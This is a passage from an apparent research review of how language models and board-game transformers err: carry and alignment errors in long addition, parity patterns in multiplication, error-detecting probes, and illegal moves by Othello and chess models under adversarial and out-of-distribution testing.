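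A noise level (σ) of 0.05 implies about 4% errors per digit, but Qwen3-4B got nearly 14% of its digits wrong in the correction test. The two tests may count digits differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the fitted σ is better evidence about where errors fall than about how many there will be.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, looked for similar patterns in much larger models. They asked the models to add two random numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums for each length, and to write only the answer. The models were released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and August 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1). Without tools, the models' accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

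Two kinds of mistake account for most of the failures. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifted the first number one place to the left would compute 5,555,550 + 123,456 and begin its answer with 567900. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum after a shift of up to ten places.

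The other kind is a close-carry error. Either the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or the digit is one too low and that column totals 10. These totals include any carry from further right.

| Model | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
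| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. Random errors are unlikely to explain either pattern. A random wrong digit would count as a close-carry error only about 2% of the time, and a random answer would almost never match six digits of a shifted sum.

Close-carry errors fit both the lookahead rule and the noise account. A column total of 9 or 10, including the incoming carry, is equivalent to a carry potential within 0.1 of a whole number. Noise of 0.05 would cause about 98% of its errors in that range, which is also the only range where the lookahead rule produces a guess. Looking at the column's digits without the incoming carry would separate the two accounts. Under the lookahead rule, every close-carry error should come from a column whose own digits add up to 9. With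 noise of 0.05, about a quarter should come from columns whose own digits add up to 8 or 10. Bie and colleagues pool these cases, but their data could be used to test which account is right.

Misalignment has a different source, and tokenization probably contributes to it. GPT-5 splits a long number from the left into groups of three digits, with a shorter group at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. It is clearly more accurate when the length is a multiple of three. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 group digits the same way. Their misalignment rates also rise and fall every three digits, and they most often shift a number by exactly three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which process digits one at a time, show no such cycle and typically shift a number by one place.

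A 60-digit sum is easier for GPT-5 than a 59-digit one, which neither a list of arithmetic rules nor a theory of carrying would have predicted. The failure arises before the model adds any column, when it has to match each digit with the one in the same place in the other number. But uneven digit groups can't be the whole cause, because the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall.

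### Do errors strike independently?

Bie and colleagues also asked whether one close-carry error makes another more likely. In the simplest case, a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. A sum with *n* close carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If *p* were 2%, the model would get 74% of such sums right.

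To test this, they took sums with exactly 15 close carries and set *p* to match each model's accuracy. They then compared the formula's predictions with the number of close carries each model got right before its first error, which they hadn't fitted. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were more reliable on the last close carry than the formula predicts.

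Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject a similar formula. They report that independent errors at each output token don't fit the way accuracy falls with length. In their account, attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens at every step, and these small errors accumulate over the length of the task. The model fails when the total error in its output vector crosses a threshold. For a task of length *c*, they derive

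accuracy = γ(*q* ÷ 2, *q* ÷ (2*rc*²)) ÷ Γ(*q* ÷ 2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The number *r* measures the noise per token, and *q* counts the directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (*rc*²)).

The following figures take *r* to be 0.0001 and compare the formula with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100:

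| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Accumulating errors leave accuracy almost perfect up to a certain length and then bring it down fast. Independent errors do damage from the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Bie and colleagues tested independence only among sums with the same number of close carries, and those sums are roughly similar in length. Raju and Netrapalli's result concerns the change from one length to another. Errors could be independent within a 75-digit sum and still have a higher *p* there than in a 20-digit one.

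They tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out reasoning before answering. After they adjusted *r* and *q* for each model and task, the formula fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected the model uses different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure, with each number broken into a list of digits, its accuracy followed the curve.

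This result makes errors harder to predict from a mechanism. If a model switches methods between lengths, a correct description of how it adds 20-digit numbers may not help much in predicting its errors on 30-digit ones.

Raju and Netrapalli also tried to reduce errors by addressing the supposed cause. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, which labelled each digit with its place. With this prompt, it was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped attention find the right digits, as the account predicts, but the prompt also changed the method of multiplying. The formula gives an average over all problems of one length, so it can't distinguish 147 + 255 from 147 + 252.

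### Tools, written working and newer models

A model that can run code can avoid these errors. When Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum, and its accuracy stayed high up to 100 digits. The remaining errors came from not using the tool or copying its answer wrongly, rather than from carrying.

Different sums are hard when models write out their working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests three post-trained checkpoints on additions that they work out in text. Accuracy was highest, between 96.8% and 100%, on sums in which a carry runs through every column. It was lowest, between 65.6% and 73.8%, on sums that look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but don't. A lookahead limit would make the real long chains hard too. The errors look more like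 they come from a rule that responds to digits resembling a chain, although the real chains may also be easy because their digits are less varied.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (May 2026) tested newer models on counting the items in long lists and found that wrong counts often had the right last digit. When lists of plain whole numbers were too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash to handle, 32 of its 47 wrong counts were exactly 100 too low. In a related scan of 56 answers beyond that length, 49 had the right last digit but only 9 had the right count.

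We would expect this if separate processes tracked the last digit and the size of the number, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. But the model tested here wrote a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each answer, so it may instead have dropped a hundred while reasoning. GPT-5.4 was never off by 50 or 100, though its test used shorter lists. These tests also involved counting rather than addition, so they don't show whether the newer models still make close-carry errors in long sums.

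### Multiplication errors that keep their parity

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so noisy carries might also explain its errors. In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this in *Close enough?*, using 16,991 products that ranged from one-digit numbers to three-digit times four-digit numbers. They tested five small open models and focused on Qwen3.5-2B, which got 56.4% of the products right.

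The noise account failed. For products of two-digit numbers, errors didn't cluster around whole-number carry potentials. The best-fitting curve had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates much worse than a flat line at their average would.

One reason may be that carries get much larger in multiplication. The potential stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. If the model's estimate is off by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed amount, a 1% error is a harmless 0.015 at a potential of 1.5 but 0.17 at 17, which would blur the peaks. Bolton and colleagues also point out that the model has to compute and combine several partial products, each of which can go wrong.

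Qwen3.5-2B wrote a wrong tens digit for 3,542 products. In 92.7% of these, the wrong digit had the right parity, so an even digit usually became another even digit. Random wrong digits would match in parity about 44% of the time. In the highest columns, the ten thousands and hundred thousands, most errors were off by one instead.

This looks more like uneven voting than noise on a single scale. If the units digit is also right, a tens digit of the right parity means the answer is off by a multiple of 20, as when a model writes 1,364 for 1,344. The toy bag of rules in the first section failed the same way. Given the units digit, a reliable rule about remainders on division by 4 would be enough to determine the parity of the tens digit. That explanation is a guess, and it can't be complete, since the hundreds digits in products of three-digit numbers showed the same effect.

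The effect also varies from model to model:

| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Qwen3.5-0.8B is slightly more accurate than its larger relative but keeps parity far less often, so two models with similar accuracy can have quite different sets of failures. Llama and Gemma show no effect, perhaps because they get so few of these products right that many of their answers are close to guesses. Bolton and colleagues haven't yet looked inside the models, so no one has tied the pattern to particular neurons.

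### Flagging errors without explaining them

Researchers can predict many errors without a theory of what causes them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* describes detectors that read the activity of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign, just before it writes the answer to a three-digit addition. One detector uses two probes, one trained to predict the digit the model will write and the other to predict the correct digit, and flags an error when they disagree. Others use a single classifier trained to predict whether the first digit will be right.

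Most of the detectors were right more than 90% of the time, and some approached 95%, on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The second probe can often recover the correct digit when the model gets it wrong. It seems to rely on a partial result that the model has computed but failed to use, rather than doing the sum itself. The study found that probes could read nearly all the digits of the two numbers by layer 5, but couldn't predict the answer well until much later layers.

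The detectors probably do more than recognise hard sums. Gemma-2-2B's results in the lookahead study suggest that checking whether the tens digits add up to 9 would score only about 77% on a balanced test.

Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers makes an error detector look more useful than it would be in practice, when most answers are right. Suppose a model gets 5% of its sums wrong, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 sums, it would catch 45 of the 50 errors but also flag 95 correct answers, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

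Detectors trained on bare sums also worked on word problems that the model solved in written steps, judging about 85% of the steps correctly. They flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. Telling the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asking it to redo that step corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%).

The detector can flag an error without showing its cause. The two probes would disagree in the same way if the model lacked a rule that separates two answers, if its rules fired too weakly, or if noise pushed its estimate across the boundary between answers. The detector also has to read the model's activity on the sum in question, so it can flag an answer that is about to be wrong but can't identify hard sums before the model has seen them.

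## Do board-game models fail where their rules run out?

About one in 10,000 of Othello-GPT's top predictions is an illegal move, a mistake that a short conventional program would never make. The 2024 forum post that called the model a bag of heuristics included a guess that these errors might occur in rare positions that the learned rules handle badly. If so, we should be able to use a list of those rules to identify which positions to check.

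### Othello-GPT's illegal moves

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Othello-GPT's illegal moves with the gaps in its rules. Singh and colleagues showed that switching off the model's neurons for a pattern mostly hurts its predictions of the moves that the pattern makes legal, but this doesn't show where the intact model fails.

To measure how often the intact model breaks the rules, Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games, drawing each move at random from its predicted probabilities. By move 59, 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. That is roughly one illegal move in 500, about 20 times the rate for the model's first choice, because a random draw sometimes picks an unlikely square. The 7% they report near the end of a game is also the cumulative chance of an illegal move up to that point, so the chance at any single move is far smaller.

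The researchers divide illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those on empty squares that capture nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. A linear probe on layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. But the researchers had inserted these illegal moves into real games, so the probe shows how the model's activity responds to an illegal move in its input and doesn't explain why the model sometimes produces one.

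A direct test looks feasible. The forum post reports neurons that match about three-quarters of Othello's board patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6% of them by a looser standard (an F1 above 0.9). The remaining tenth are the obvious candidates for gaps. Researchers could collect positions where one of those patterns alone makes a square legal, and check whether the model gives that square too little probability.

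This test would look for legal moves that the model overlooks, which don't count as errors when researchers check only its first choice. To explain an illegal first choice, researchers would need to find rules that fire when they shouldn't, as neuron L1N421 sometimes does. They would also need many positions, because we would expect only about six illegal first choices among the 60,000 positions the post used to test its neurons.

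### Teaching Othello models something new

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and other researchers began testing whether models treat two move sequences alike when both lead to the same position. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a test of what a trained model learns from a small new task.

An Othello game that starts with C5, C6 and D6 reaches the same board as one that starts with D6, C6 and C5. The new task gives every board a random label, 0 or 1, so both sequences have the same label. The researchers fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences and look at its predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times, each time starting again with new random labels. A model that relies on the board should always give the two sequences the same label, and its labels for two different boards should match only as often as expected by chance.

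Each of these requirements has a score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The sequences were openings of up to ten moves, chosen to be reorderings of one another so that a model couldn't do well just by noticing which squares the players had used. Besides a transformer, Vafa and colleagues tested four recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from move to move instead of looking back at the whole list:

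| Model | Same board: no Othello training | Same board: trained on Othello | Different boards: no Othello training | Different boards: trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

After training on Othello, all five models ranked a legal move first at least 99.2% of the time. But the training didn't make the transformer any better at treating identical boards alike, and it made all five models worse at telling different boards apart.

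Vafa and colleagues suspect that the models group boards by their legal next moves. To check this, they tested how well the models tell two different boards apart. The transformer scored 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones, and the other models showed the same gap. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write out the board. When a model got the board wrong, the legal moves on the board it wrote often still matched those on the true board.

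Even a model with a perfect record of the board would lose points on the test's score for different boards. Two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels, but the model would represent them almost identically, and after 100 examples it would tend to label them alike. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other more than boards with different legal moves, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

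The score for identical boards is harder to dismiss. The order of the moves changed the transformer's predictions even when the resulting board was the same, so the fine-tuned model must have used something besides the board. This fits what researchers have found inside Othello-GPT, which contains information about the moves and the move number as well as the board.

Othello training helped when the new task was an ordinary question about the board. The transformer with that training correctly judged whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without it. On whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the training raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5%. So the claim that these models don't use the board on new tasks is too strong, at least for the transformer. A safer conclusion is that they will do worst on tasks that depend on differences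 between boards with the same legal moves. That prediction comes from thinking about the training goal, and nobody derived it from a rule inside the network.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Adam Karvonen argued in 2024 that language models trained on records of chess games develop a world model of chess. Part of his evidence was that probes could read the board from the models' activity. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) reused two of Karvonen's collections of games, but tested its models against opponents designed to make them break the rules.

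They call a model sound if it always chooses a legal move when there is one. In symbols, if W(*s*) is the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the model's choice, then

*m*(*s*) is in W(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* that has a legal continuation.

A sound model doesn't have to produce every legal move, so it could be sound without ever castling. But a single illegal choice in any position proves that a model is unsound, and Balogh and Jelasity tried to find one efficiently.

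Researchers trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, using six collections of games and four training methods. The models receive only lists of moves. Those trained on the largest collections chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in new games of the kind they had trained on.

In the test, an adversary plays White and the model plays Black, starting from the first ten moves of a game in the training data. The adversary plays only legal moves, and it succeeds if the model's top-ranked move is ever illegal. The strongest adversaries look one move ahead. For each legal move, they calculate the probability the model would then give to illegal replies, and they play the move that makes this probability highest. One version counts only the most likely illegal reply, and another adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. The weaker adversaries include one that plays random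 legal moves.

These are the success rates, over 1,000 games each, against models trained in the ordinary way to predict the next token. The look-ahead column is for the version that adds up all illegal replies:

| Training games | Random moves | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random games | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random games | 67.3% | 99.4% |
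| 500,000 high-quality games | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million games by the engine Stockfish | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human games from the website Lichess | 10.7% | 48.1% |

None of the models is sound. A legal-move rate of 99.75% or more on ordinary games is a poor guide to how easily an opponent can find a position where the model fails.

These successes include games where the model made an illegal move and games where it ended the game too early. When the likeliest-reply version played the model trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. For the model trained on 500,000 random games, 84.2% of games ended with an illegal move.

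Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the illegal moves by type. For every model, the most common types were moves with a piece that couldn't move (for instance, because another piece blocked it or the king was in check) and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and invalid castling. Models trained on random games made illegal moves mostly with the king, while those trained to predict the next token on large collections of human or engine games made them mostly with pawns.

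This comes closest to showing which rules fail, but it counts errors after they happen rather than predicting them. It also can't distinguish errors caused by a bad rule from those caused by losing track of the board. If a model moves a bishop through a pawn, for example, it may have lost track of the pawn. Only an attempt to move a piece that doesn't exist or belongs to the opponent clearly shows that the model has the board wrong.

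Another training method taught models to spread probability evenly over all legal options. The model trained this way on 10 million random games averaged 81 moves against the likeliest-reply adversary, compared with 52 for its ordinary counterpart. But many such models collapsed once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models don't use an abstract record of the board, which wouldn't depend on the length of the game. A simpler explanation is that the models follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the longest game.

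### Openings that nobody plays

The Lichess model looks much sounder than the models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because the test began with familiar openings, so they replaced those openings with random legal moves. For this test they used the likeliest-reply version of the look-ahead adversary:

| Opening | White plays at random | White looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
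| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | 38–39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

Their explanation is that a model trained on human games learns to play moves that are sensible as well as legal. It concentrates its probability on a few good moves, which tend to bring the game back to positions like those in its training games. After enough random moves, it can no longer bring the game back to such positions.

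The results with a friendly opponent fit this. When White played the legal move that the Lichess model rated most likely, the failure rate was 28.7% from a familiar opening and 20.3% after 20 random moves, and it reached 35.1% only after 60. Most of the failures from familiar openings were false endings, which isn't surprising, since about 70% of the Lichess games stop early, usually because someone resigns. So an unfamiliar opening does much less harm when both sides then play moves the model rates as likely.

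A game with 60 random opening moves gives the model both a stranger position and a longer history to track than a game with ten, so the test mixes the two effects. Starting some games after 60 moves of human play would have separated them.

### A board that comes too late

One of the weaker adversaries chooses the move that makes a linear probe's reconstruction of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the model chose its moves from that reconstruction, errors in it should lead to illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, this adversary succeeded only 54.1% of the time, less often than random play.

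Balogh and Jelasity report several more signs that the probed board and the choice of move are largely unrelated. When they trained some models to predict the board as well as moves, the probe's accuracy on pieces rose from 88% to practically 100% for 10 million random games, but the likeliest-reply adversary succeeded just as often as before. In the Lichess model, only 19% of the illegal moves that the board-confusing adversary forced would have been legal on the probed board. In every model, the change in activity that would most improve the move prediction was almost at right angles to the change that would most improve the probe's board. They conclude that the probed board plays no causal role in most of the models.

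In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing the model's internal record of the board reliably changes which moves it predicts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the researchers tested different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the output of the last layer. After that, the model only multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get its logits. A single multiplication can't work out from a list of pieces whether a bishop's path is clear, so any use of the board has to happen earlier. Othello-GPT computes most of its board by about layer 5 of 8 and uses it to predict moves in the layers after that, which is why edits to the earlier layers affect its predictions.

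We would therefore expect the right angles at the last layer even in a model that had worked out every move from the board. The same goes for the models trained to produce the board as well as moves. That training doesn't require a model to compute the board early enough to use it, so a perfect board in the last layer needn't help it choose a legal move.

Flaws in the probes may also have skewed the adversary's search. The probes label pieces as black or white, whereas the best Othello probes use "mine" and "yours", and the Lichess model's probe gets about 8% of pieces wrong. An adversary that searches for the probe's mistakes may often find positions that cause errors in the probe but not in the model.

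The models could still differ. Othello-GPT learned from random games, so it has to identify every legal move, which is hard without tracking the board. A model of human chess can often rely on simple heuristics, such as recapturing a piece on the square where the opponent has just taken one. To find out, someone would have to edit the board representation in the middle layers of these chess models and see whether their moves change. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit any activity, so they inferred "no causal role" from the models' behavior and the geometry of one layer.

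### When the model can see the board

Chess transformers do much better when they don't have to track the position. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. Like the Leela network, this model receives the whole position as input. It can still make illegal moves, because nothing restricts its output to legal ones.

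They removed from the training data every position that players can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on positions like these, and on some much stranger ones:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
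| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Positions from games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions (back row shuffled) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Agreement with Stockfish depends partly on how many good moves a position offers, so the second column exaggerates some of the differences. An opening position has many reasonable moves, and in Chess960 the model's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. With the crowd of knights, it was among the top ten only 13.8% of the time.

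Its play over whole games weakened in the same way. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. At Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it played against a related engine that supports the variant and came last. Its ability to make legal moves declined less than its strategy. Even in Horde, 96% of its moves were legal, and it won 107 of its 500 games.

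Mészáros and colleagues take the legal-move rates as evidence that the model has learned rules it can combine in new ways. That seems right, because a lookup table would be no help on a board with 15 knights, and most of the model's moves there were legal. But as with the edited Othello boards that no game can produce, a bag of rules could also explain the result if each rule covers one piece and the squares it can reach.

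The rates also make the model look more reliable than it is, because they count single moves. In standard chess, 99.92% of its moves were legal, and in Chess960, 99.36% were. If errors are independent and the model makes 40 moves per game, about 3% of its standard games would contain an illegal move, compared with 23% in Chess960 and 81% in Horde. These per-game estimates are fairer to compare with Balogh and Jelasity's success rates, which are for whole games, although Mészáros and colleagues used no adversary that searches for illegal moves.

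The failed rule is identified only for the puzzles with promoted pieces. The model made four illegal moves in 1,000 of these puzzles, and each time it moved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing the king to check. It got the other 338 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece right.

### Tracking the exact position

Showing a model the board removes errors that come from losing track of the position. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) study this tracking separately by training models to follow the position without choosing moves. The models read 10 million human games and, after every move, output the contents of all 64 squares along with details such as whose turn it is, who may still castle and how many moves the players have made. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 of these labels are right.

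They trained a transformer and three recurrent networks at four sizes, and tested them on human games, on random legal games, and on random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. For the largest size, about 40 million parameters, the share of exact positions was:

| Test games | Average length | Four models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 69 moves | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random, cut to human lengths | 69 moves | 96.60–99.03% |
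| Random, full length | 328 moves | 61.19–81.13% |

The four models look equally good on human games, and almost perfect, but they make far more errors on random games shortened to the same length. Gated DeltaNet, one of the recurrent networks, gets 0.04% of positions wrong in human games and 1.29% in the random ones, about 30 times as many. Only the positions and the order of the moves are new in the random games. Every move also occurs somewhere in the training data, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the extra errors.

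Most of the drop in the last row comes from length. Gated DeltaNet came second of the four on the shortened random games and last on the full ones, so tracking strange positions and tracking long games seem to be partly separate skills. Some errors in long games may be in the move number rather than the pieces, because random games can reach move numbers that rarely occur in human games. A wrong move number is enough to make a position inexact.

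The results for smaller models are relevant to the argument that Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a game. Recurrent networks don't have this limit, because they can update the position they have already computed. With about 8 million parameters and two layers, the transformer got 74.4% of human positions exactly right, while the recurrent networks got between 96.6% and 99.1%. With six layers, the difference on human games disappears.

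### Search, strangeness and rules

The adversaries find exact positions in which a model fails, but they do it by running the model on many possible moves and reading its probabilities. Like the detectors of arithmetic errors, they can't identify a hard input without running the model on it. We can predict in advance that models will make more errors in positions from random openings and random games, and they do. But this category includes most legal chess positions, the models still get most individual moves right in it, and no one predicted how high the error rates would be.

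These studies also don't change a model's errors by intervening on a mechanism inside it. Balogh and Jelasity changed how they trained their models, which affected how long the models lasted but didn't show which part was at fault. Cao and colleagues leave steering Othello-GPT's activity towards particular kinds of illegal move for future work.

The fourth standard, ruling out rival accounts, is the hardest for this evidence to meet. A lookup table, a bag of heuristics and a noisy general procedure would all do worse on unfamiliar positions. So the results count against a perfect model of the game, which nobody was defending, but they don't favour a bag of heuristics over the other two accounts.

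Pinned pieces might allow a sharper test. Whether a chess piece may move can depend on the line of squares running through it to its own king, much as a legal move in Othello depends on a line of discs. If a chess model has separate rules for separate lines, it should lack rules for some of them. It should then make errors on nearly every pin along those lines, whatever else is on the board, and hardly any on the others. A general procedure with noise would spread its errors across all the lines. Four errors are far too few to distinguish these possibilities, but researchers can generate millions of positions with pinned pieces. They could also look for neurons that detect pins on each line, and record which lines have none before testing the model's moves.
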